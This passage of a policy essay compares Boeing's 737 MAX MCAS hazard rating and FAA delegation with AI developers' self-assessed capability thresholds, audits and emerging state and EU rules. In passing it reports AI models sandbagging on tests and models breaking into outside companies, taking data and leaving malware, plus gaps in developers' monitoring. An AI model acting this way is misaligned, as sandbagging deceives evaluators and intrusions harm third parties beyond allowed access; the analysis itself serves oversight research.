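METR also had access to confidential material. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for some of those omissions, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Anthropic's policy required it to show the full version to outsiders only if it had already concluded that a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or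 if the trust had asked for a review.

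## Where the comparison between Boeing and AI developers holds and where it fails

Several writers have used the 737 MAX as a warning about AI, but nobody seems to have compared the severity rating of MCAS with a capability threshold in detail. Most compare the institutions, describing how a regulator let a company check its own product and people died. The rating allows a closer comparison because it was a single judgment that a hazard fell below a given level of severity. An AI developer makes the same kind of judgment when it finds that a model has not reached a capability threshold.

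### The 737 MAX in writing about AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sustained comparison. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster and describes how an organization comes to accept a practice that breaks its own safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett and colleagues find the same pressures, including tight schedules and weakening outside oversight, behind *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX. They argue that AI developers now define, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing certified its own work.

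The idea fits MCAS only partly. The assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly had survived decades without an obvious disaster, but Boeing's engineers had not grown used to false activations, because they rated the failure years before it happened in service. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns. That claim goes beyond the records, because the participants in the June 2016 meeting themselves decided against a redesign.

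Clark and Hadfield (2020) draw a lesson about oversight in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They blame the FAA for relying on Boeing with little supervision, and cite a 2015 government audit that found one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. They imagine an independent company responsible for guaranteeing that typical pilots could learn a new aircraft within a day. Such a company would have had a reason to test MCAS on ordinary pilots.

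*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also sees a dangerous conflict of interest in letting companies certify themselves. But it warns that outside auditors who lack expertise can become "rubber stamps", a risk that also existed at the FAA's small Boeing office.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, covering who designs the tests, collects the evidence and judges it in nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors do most of this work. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, because the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify.

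The study describes who does the auditing and states that it did not measure how well the auditing works. The 737 MAX is an awkward case for the study, which lists aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, because the FAA delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. By the study's rough estimate, the FAA had about 1,800 people doing comparable work, but its Boeing office had 45. A regulator can therefore be large and formally in charge even when very few people examine the part that matters.

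Shorter articles tend to get the details wrong. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) argues that AI executives face the same conflict between profit and safety. However, it calls MCAS an autopilot flaw, although MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. Quartz used the crashes to question the certification of self-driving cars and accused Boeing of a "cold-blooded calculation", for which there is little evidence.

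Freedman and Hadfield (2026) use Boeing as the good example in their Fortune commentary, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They write that if Boeing found a structural problem, it would not be the only one deciding whether the aircraft was ready to fly. That is true of an aircraft as a whole, but the FAA let Boeing approve both of the relevant safety assessments for MCAS.

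### Six likenesses

The table pairs one fact about MCAS with one about AI developers for each point.

| Point | Boeing | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A costly rating | Rating a false activation "hazardous" in ordinary flight would have meant more analysis and probably a second sensor | Rating Astra "Critical" led OpenAI to delay parts of its development and release |
| Assumed human behavior | Pilots would trim promptly and fully | Google DeepMind doubts that outsiders would try much harder than its own staff to use a model for AI research |
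| Conditions missing from tests | The simulator runs had no stick shaker or false airspeed | Biology tests use harmless tasks in place of weapons work |
| Changes after the rating | Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer | Users connect released models to new tools |
| Reviewers on the payroll | Boeing paid about 1,500 authorized representatives | OpenAI staff advise on a model's risk, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice |
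| Evidence kept inside | The FAA apparently never saw the slow simulator run | Anthropic left examples of weak monitoring out of a public report |

Ratings have more direct consequences at AI companies than they did at Boeing. A Boeing engineer could have chosen a higher hazard rating and still hoped to keep pilot training at Level B. OpenAI's policy ties specific safeguards to each rating, so anyone rating a model knows roughly what each rating would require of the company.

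Boeing and the AI developers both had to guess how people would behave. Boeing relied on pilots to prevent harm, so its danger was overestimating them. When a developer tests whether a model helps people make weapons, the danger is underestimating the user, who is trying to cause harm. A cautious Boeing would have planned for a startled pilot, and a cautious AI developer plans for a patient and skilled attacker, but a company's own test staff are a poor substitute for either.

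AI developers have a better excuse than Boeing did for leaving things out of their tests. Boeing could have added the missing alarms to its simulator, but AI developers cannot run a fully realistic test of weapons work. The excuse is weaker in cybersecurity, where testers can build a realistic network and let the model attack it.

Changes made after the rating are a bigger problem for AI. MCAS had one significant change, and Boeing knew exactly how large it was. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument that includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in tools and prompting. Once a model has used up that margin, the developer has to make the argument again.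 Boeing's rating had no such limit and stayed in place after the design changed.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is the nearest parallel to Boeing's use of reviewers on its own payroll. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher.

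METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen people all said no, up to one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. Boeing likewise drew a conclusion about all pilots from very few simulator runs.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because of METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The comparison favors Anthropic here because Anthropic gave METR non-public material and let it publish its objections, while no outside group had that role for Boeing's coordination sheets.

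Dissent also becomes public more easily at AI companies than it did at Boeing. Barkett and colleagues point to former OpenAI employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who criticized the company in public after leaving. The slow simulator run took place in 2012 but became public only through the investigations after the crashes. However, that run was a specific result that contradicted a specific rating. Former employees usually complain about a company's priorities, so outsiders may not learn from them which test results the staff disputed.

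### Where the two cases differ

The FAA had legal power over Boeing and delegated some of it to the company. It could take back the delegated work, refuse a certificate or ground the fleet. AI developers, by contrast, set most capability thresholds themselves and can rewrite them. The law has begun to matter more. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices align with a California law and a European code of practice, but its own Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

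Boeing's hazard rating proved wrong even with a regulator overseeing it, which makes the case in one way more worrying for AI, where developers judge their models by their own standards. These developers also lack one of Boeing's defenses. Boeing's engineers could say that they had used assumptions the FAA accepted, but a developer that misjudges its model can't blame anyone else for a standard it set itself.

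Aviation also has an agreed scale for rating risks and a long record of failures, and nobody has comparable data for AI. *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, cites as an example the risk matrix used by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The matrix has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and it requires more severe harms to be less likely.

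An example from Buhl and colleagues shows how far developers are from having such data. Purely as an illustration, they limit the chance that an AI system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to one in ten million per year. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would reach a billion hours in about 63 years. The illustrative AI limit is therefore about 160,000 times stricter than the FAA's limit for a single type of catastrophic failure in that fleet. The events differ in size, but no developer could support a probability that low with test results.

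In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue more broadly against copying older industries. They discuss drugs, but their reasoning also applies to aircraft. A regulator that approves products needs to know what the product is, where to look for harm and whether the company has done the tests. Drug regulators usually know these things, partly because researchers know how to measure harms such as liver damage, but the most advanced AI models are harder to define and their possible harms are open-ended.

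The gap between aviation and AI was smaller for MCAS than for part failures, because the MCAS hazard rating depended on how the crew would respond. The FAA had precise limits for how often a part could fail but no way to estimate how often a crew would fail to cope. Engineers relied on judgment instead, as AI developers do.

The two kinds of rating also measure different things. Engineers rated the severity of MCAS by assuming that it malfunctioned and asking how bad the result would be. A capability threshold mostly concerns what a model can do when it works as intended. A second sensor would have made a false activation of MCAS much rarer, but adding a second copy of a model does not reduce the information about weapons that the first can provide.

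*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a different lesson from MCAS, that a safety-relevant decision "must never rest on one unvalidated feed". That is good advice for anyone building an AI agent that acts on incoming data, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a model is below a biology threshold.

Boeing's experience is more relevant to ratings of misalignment risk than to ratings of what a model could teach a terrorist. Freedman and Hadfield treat the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a failure of oversight, and it resembles a malfunction much more than the misuse of a working model.

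Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, has no counterpart at Boeing. Because of it, a developer may run the right test and still get a misleading result, and so may an outside tester. A more realistic simulator run would have corrected much of Boeing's mistake, but AI developers may not have such a simple remedy.

Finally, investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause. Joe Jacobsen, then an FAA engineer, told a Senate committee that after the first crash it was "immediately obvious" to him that the aircraft had a serious design flaw. He saw in the data that the stabilizer kept moving because of a faulty angle-of-attack reading, and he learned a few days later that MCAS used only one sensor (Jacobsen, 2024).

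AI incidents can go unnoticed for much longer than plane crashes. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the break-ins happened after a contractor mistakenly gave the models internet access during testing. The models took data from one company, and another ended up with malware on its systems.

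Anthropic had the records all along, but nobody had looked at them. An AI developer's logs can be as informative as a flight recorder, but investigators read the recorder because there has been a crash. If a model helps someone over many ordinary-looking conversations, there may be no event that prompts anyone to read the logs. An error like Boeing's could then persist through many models, for longer than the five months between the two crashes.

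### One disaster, chosen in hindsight

A skeptic could accept all of these similarities and still reject the conclusion. People study the 737 MAX because it crashed. Manufacturers have rated the severity of thousands of possible failures on their own aircraft, and most of those ratings have led to no known disaster. If 20 types of airliner each needed 1,000 ratings, one disastrous rating would be one in 20,000, which would hardly prove that companies cannot assess themselves.

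Aviation's safety record, which Brundage and colleagues call exceptional compared with other forms of transport, supports the skeptic, because delegation was part of the system that produced it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarizing a study of AI in aviation, found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety in the industry. It cited the 737 MAX as a reason for companies to be careful, since mistakes can bring huge fines, lost contracts and lasting reputational damage.

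This objection is right that a single case can't show how often self-assessment fails, and three cases can't either. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how such failures happen, not how often. They also admit that the full evidence for their theory appears only after a disaster, and that what they see at AI companies could equally be organizations learning under difficult conditions.

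But a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wrong rating can stay hidden for a long time. A fleet of three hundred airliners flies about a million hours a year, so a failure that happens once in ten million hours would take ten years, on average, to appear. Until then, nobody would know if engineers had rated it too low. The NTSB suspected that other aircraft had the same weakness as the 737 MAX, which suggests that some ratings may have looked good only by luck.

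The financial cost of an accident is also a limited deterrent. Boeing could have guessed what two crashes would cost, but that did not make anyone reopen the hazard rating. A company has less to fear if nobody can trace the harm its product causes.

Aviation also learned much of what it knows about safety from accidents. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation since powered flight began. AI developers would need a better safety record than that, without the same experience to draw on, and Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

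The Boeing case is most useful as a source of questions about particular assessments, such as whether a test included the conditions of real use and whether someone revised the rating when the product changed. Reviewers can ask these questions without knowing a failure rate. If the answers are good, the comparison with Boeing is a weak argument against that developer.

### Developers who have conceded thresholds

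AI developers have also rated their own products as more dangerous when doing so hurt their interests, which Boeing never did. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical on evidence from only a few systems and acknowledged that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without establishing that the model needed them, and released the later Claude Opus 4.5 under the same standard.

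These decisions need explaining if companies always rate themselves in their own favor. One explanation is that AI developers know more about this kind of danger. Barkett and colleagues accept that the field is far more aware of its risks than Boeing was at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness is not enough if the incentives stay the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

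Still, a developer that concedes one threshold may not concede the next, and Anthropic's record gives a reason for doubt. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed a biology threshold. With Claude Opus 4.6, its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for automated research, and it relied on the staff survey to conclude that the model had not. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was probably right but that the system for deciding had "broken down". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, which makes it likely to be correct, but Anthropic had stopped treating uncertainty as a reason to concede a threshold.

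Developers have also reduced the consequences they face for conceding some risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near some danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and several of the reviewers share its worries, which may explain some of the harshness, but the commitments did change. If a developer no longer has to pause when it crosses a threshold, its willingness to admit a crossing is weaker evidence of how it would behave if it did have to pause.

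Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by what prompts a company to change its policy. A company that is learning would change it when new safety information arrives, while one that is drifting would loosen it when competitors get ahead. The revision histories are public, but Barkett and colleagues leave the analysis to future work.

Admitting that a model may be dangerous also reduces risk only to the extent that safeguards follow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Vendors had done some vetting, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone used the gap to work on a weapon. Even so, Anthropic lacked one of its main safeguards on a large number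 of conversations for eleven months after deciding that the models might be dangerous enough to need it.

Astra's rating was probably also easier for OpenAI to concede than most, because its staff could hardly explain away working attacks on real software. With a new kind of biological weapon, experts are more likely to disagree about what the results of a harmless laboratory task imply. Boeing's engineers had similarly ambiguous evidence in 2012, when one pilot coped and another did not, and they kept the lower rating.

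## Reforms in aviation and matching rules for AI

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed what manufacturers must tell the FAA and how much of the checking they can do themselves. The act kept delegated certification, which Congress had encouraged, as Elias noted in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

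The rules for AI are newer and lighter than those for aviation. California's SB 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (2026) require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. There are also several proposals for a US federal law, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

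### Making the rating matter less

The redesigned MCAS no longer needs pilots to react quickly. The FAA (2020) describes these changes to the flight control software:

- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the trim switches no longer reset it.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone.
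- A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down false stabilizer commands from either.

The sensor comparison alone would probably have prevented both crashes, because the two sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by about 60 degrees on the Ethiopian one. If both sensors gave the same false reading, MCAS would move the stabilizer once and stop within the limit.

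The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing's "major" rating had relied heavily on the assumption that crews would respond quickly. The new design should keep the aircraft safe even if engineers misjudge pilots' reaction times.

The review also uncovered problems unrelated to the sensor. Boeing and the FAA found a very rare computer fault that would have required a quick response from the pilots, and Boeing added the monitor to deal with it. Boeing also found that some of the stabilizer's wiring did not meet the FAA's rules on wire separation.

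Every US airline pilot eventually had to complete a special course before flying the 737 MAX, including one session in a full flight simulator. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid simulator training for an earlier version of MCAS, which needed it much more.

The closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that works even if the developer has underestimated the model. OpenAI described some in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Like the new limit on MCAS, these measures reduce the damage a mistake can do, and they apply regardless of how capable the model appears in tests.

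It is harder to do the same for misuse. A developer could filter answers about dangerous biology on every model, including those it has found to be below the threshold, but the filters would block some legitimate research and use computing power, whereas Boeing's second sensor was already on the aircraft. California's law leaves the choice to the company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer must document its own governance, mitigation and security practices.

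### Telling the regulator about dangerous features

The 2020 Act tells the FAA to make manufacturers submit safety-critical information about their airliners, even where the FAA has delegated the work of checking it. The FAA's proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), covers five kinds:

1. Details of any system that can affect the flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots
2. Details of the autopilot and automatic throttle
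3. Failures or conditions that the manufacturer expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic
4. Poor handling that would break FAA rules if software did not correct it
5. Safety assessments for flight controls, autopilots and anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

Under the proposal, Boeing would have had to report MCAS as a system that moves the aircraft without a command, along with the handling problem that MCAS corrected. The proposal's best feature is that neither duty depends on a severity rating. If manufacturers had to report only failures they had rated "hazardous" or worse, a rating that was too low would also prevent the FAA from learning about the system.

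It is less clear whether Boeing would have had to report the slow simulator run. Boeing still rated the failure "major" in ordinary flight, so it could have argued that it had no catastrophic failure to report.

The FAA published this proposal more than three years after the Act. It expected the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already submitted much of the information. This suggests the benefit would also be modest, though a specific list makes it harder to leave something out by accident.

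California's disclosure rules for AI developers are less specific. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say what part outside evaluators played, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It must also regularly send the state summaries of its internal assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A summary could easily omit a single bad test result comparable to Boeing's slow simulator run.

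The states also require incident reports. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). California normally gives them 15 days to report, and New York gives them 72 hours. Because these reports are filed after something has gone wrong, the FAA would have learned about the crash of Lion Air flight 610 from one, but not about MCAS.

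Developers can have good security reasons for keeping some results from the public, and SB 53 lets them redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Khan, a policy analyst, reviewed OpenAI's similar federal proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and objected that the company would both write the report and decide what to withhold, under headings "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests that developers file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, who could check that it is complete.

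Aviation already works partly this way. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* requires the FAA to keep certain safety reports from the public, including those that companies submit voluntarily, though the FAA still reads them. Under the EU code, developers similarly send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and can publish a shorter one.

### Testing assumptions about people

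For the redesign, Boeing and the FAA tested two-person crews in an engineering simulator. Some of the pilots worked for Boeing and others came from airlines in the US and abroad, with different levels of experience. In 2012 Boeing had relied on very few simulator runs.

Congress also wanted the FAA to examine these assumptions for other aircraft. The 2020 Act required an expert review of manufacturers' assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond, including when a failure sets off several conflicting alerts. The review was supposed to begin within 30 days.

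The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade group, studied the recommendations that followed the crashes. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), found that there was still no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment. It proposed that manufacturers develop a method themselves, in which they would record each assumption and test it on representative pilots, with the failure on its own and in combination with its effects on other cockpit systems.

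Boeing did not do this test for MCAS. The trade group's members would write the method and then apply it to their own aircraft, so they have an interest in keeping it cheap. But their engineers know where such assumptions are hidden.

Most of the content of *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA's new rule on how manufacturers assess failures, predates the 737 MAX. The rule mainly concerns latent failures, which go unnoticed when they happen and become dangerous when something else fails. An industry working group recommended consistent requirements in 2010. The European regulator adopted them in January 2020 and the FAA in August 2024. A single failure could falsely activate MCAS, so stricter limits on combinations of failures would not have prevented a false activation.

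The guidance published with the rule is more relevant because it covers checking that pilots will recognize a failure and respond in time, although manufacturers can choose another way to show compliance. The guidance also answers a 2014 NTSB recommendation, made after the battery failures on Boeing's 787, that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA took ten years to act on that recommendation. AI developers replace their models many times in ten years, so a regulator this slow would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

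For AI, the assumption that most needs testing is how much an attacker could get a model to do. Under the EU code, developers' tests should match the skill and effort of the people likely to misuse the model. US state laws mostly let developers choose and describe their methods.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a stricter approach in a fictional account of how the group's August 2026 proposals might work. Government specialists test a company's model before its safeguards are added, using tools the company lacks. They find that the model has crossed a cyber threshold, although the company's own tests had put it just below. The regulator later sets a minimum standard for eliciting a model's capabilities in every developer's cyber tests.

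A story cannot show that government testers would do better than a company's own staff, but the proposal would at least let a second team repeat the test without knowing or caring which result the company needs.

### Assessing a product again after it changes

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016 without updating its hazard assessment. The 2020 Act addresses such changes in several ways. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's section on type certificates, a manufacturer that wants to modify an approved airliner must first list every new system and planned change in a single document. The FAA must also set milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed so much that it now counts as novel or unusual. Manufacturers must report any new information or design change that would materially alter what they told the FAA before.

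The opening document would not have helped much with MCAS, because the system was fairly weak when Boeing first described it. The continuing duty to report changes would have mattered more. A later draft FAA policy would make this duty harder to avoid by classing every safety-critical change to an existing design as major, as Broderick reported in *New FAA Policy Would Mandate 'Safety Critical' Changes As 'Major'*.

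California requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Deciding what counts as substantial is difficult. Boeing's engineers decided that a fourfold increase in stabilizer movement did not require a new failure analysis, and an AI developer could similarly persuade itself that another round of training was only a minor update.

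A rule can avoid this problem by requiring an assessment before a model moves to a new stage, because that move is a matter of fact, however small the developers think the latest change was. OpenAI's November 2026 rules require one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases.

Such reviews cannot catch improvements after release, when users connect the model to new tools, but regularly scheduled ones can. Under the EU code, developers generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the original reasoning. Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a much shorter deadline for reporting changes in how AI research is done. In its scenario, a company that hands much of its model testing to AI agents has to tell the government within four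 business days.

### Limits on delegation, and protection for reviewers

The FAA made every compliance decision about the MCAS redesign itself. For ordinary certification, the 2020 Act bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior, a limit that bears directly on MCAS. The FAA must also approve each authorized representative individually, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work.

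Congress also set up an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with delegated powers. Its *Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) on Boeing drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents and over 250 interviews. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. It thought Boeing's reorganization of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities to interfere with representatives. But managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through pay and layoff rankings.

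So three years after the Act, Boeing could still penalize a representative who displeased it. This risk may be impossible to remove completely while the manufacturer pays the representative's salary. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) takes a different approach by requiring aircraft manufacturers, among others, to run a formal system for finding and managing hazards. Such a system gives employees who are not representatives a way to report concerns.

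In July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate, while a type certificate approves the design itself. The aviation magazine Airways (2026) stressed that the July decision does not let Boeing certify the designs again. The difference matters because an aircraft can be built exactly as intended and still have a dangerous design.

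The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and later returned this power gradually. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. After eight months of data, the FAA found that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, so it let Boeing take over issuing them.

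This was a sensible way to test a company's self-assessment, because the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own on similar aircraft. The test was imperfect because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, so it had every reason to be careful. The method also suits production better than design, since a factory produces many similar aircraft, while a company rates a particular failure only once.

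AI developers do not act on a regulator's behalf, so lawmakers have no delegated authority to limit. They have instead protected employees who raise concerns. California protects people who report AI safety violations. Illinois also requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These protections help people who already believe that their company is doing something wrong. Most of Boeing's representatives don't seem to have believed that. They asked colleagues about MCAS, got reassuring answers and went back to work. An outsider asking them questions would help such people more. In the *Frontier Scenario*, 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently inside the company, as bank supervisors do at the largest US banks. The examiners can read internal test results and see who raised a concern with whom.

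### Independent review, and who should pay for it

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA asked a board of experts who had not worked on the plane's original certification to review the new MCAS. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists members from NASA, the Transportation Department's research center and the FAA itself. They worked separately from the FAA office that oversees Boeing, and their job included challenging both that office's assumptions and Boeing's.

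The board found the redesign safe on condition that Boeing and the FAA dealt with 11 points. For example, Boeing had to explain a mistake in its fault tree for a runaway stabilizer at low altitude and fix a computer fault found in simulator tests. The board also raised eight broader issues that could be resolved later. Some were still open when the aircraft returned to service, including how to help pilots prioritize a warning that their airspeed readings disagree.

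These experts worked for the government, whereas many proposals for AI rely on private auditors whom the developer hires. An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can go wrong with that arrangement. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and 473 plants took part. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed it:

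1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers went back to a sample of the plants and measured the pollution again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would make a plant appear compliant without raising suspicion. In the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants.

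The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. AI developers also differ from Gujarat's factories, because an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again, but there is no equally reliable second measurement of what a model cannot do. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that an assessor from outside a company may still not be independent of it.

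Illinois has adopted something close to Gujarat's old system. It is the first US state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and each developer hires its own auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that had carefully followed a poor framework. The FAA's draft review of MCAS in February 2019 had the same weakness.

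The law is still better than taking a company's word. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a move from making companies describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. An audit might have caught a fault like the one at Anthropic, where filters did not run on some traffic for eleven months. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that New York's law has no audit requirement.

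The EU code goes further and asks for independent outside evaluators to test the models themselves. But the developer appoints these evaluators, and it does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

The federal proposals differ most on what happens when a model fails. OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate frontier models before release, but the center could not block one. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later and modeled on the FAA, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A White House order from the same period relies on voluntary checks.

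| Law or proposal | Outside assessment | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must report it | None specified for the assessment itself |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 by an auditor the developer retains | State can seek penalties for violations |
| EU code of practice | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | The developer must take them into account |
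| OpenAI's blueprint | Government evaluation before release, and an annual audit | Government cannot block release |
| Anthropic's plan | Government-backed testing like the FAA's | Government can block or reverse release |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Resident examiners and government tests | Developer must apply the safeguards in its own framework |

The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not know that it had a reason to, so its power to block the aircraft was of limited use. Ideally, an assessor would have both full access to information and the power to block a release. If it can have only one, full access might do more good, at least if the assessor can publish what it finds.

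### Delay, secrecy and too few assessors

Thorough review takes time. More than 40 full-time FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the 737 MAX's return to service. They were reviewing changes to one system and related parts of an aircraft the FAA already knew. In the *Frontier Scenario*, government testers have 30 days to examine a new model. Doing 60,000 hours of work in that time would take about 375 people working 160 hours each.

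Nobody has shown that a model needs that much scrutiny, and much of an AI test can run automatically. But a deadline shifts the risk of delay from the company to the public. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the government had not finished testing it by the deadline. Khan points out that the check would constrain developers only to the extent that the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

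Annual audits have the opposite problem of being too slow to delay anything. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's definition of a large developer starts at $500 million in annual revenue, and the state laws use nearly identical definitions. For a company of that size, the maximum fine would be 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it would be a much smaller share. A company could reasonably treat the fine as a small business expense, though it may care more about the publicity.

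Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that aviation's rules requiring documentation and outside checks have helped innovation by making companies' legal obligations clear. The argument has some merit, but Boeing put new engines on an old airframe partly to avoid a slow and expensive certification. Strict rules for new products can encourage companies to present a new product as a small change to an old one.

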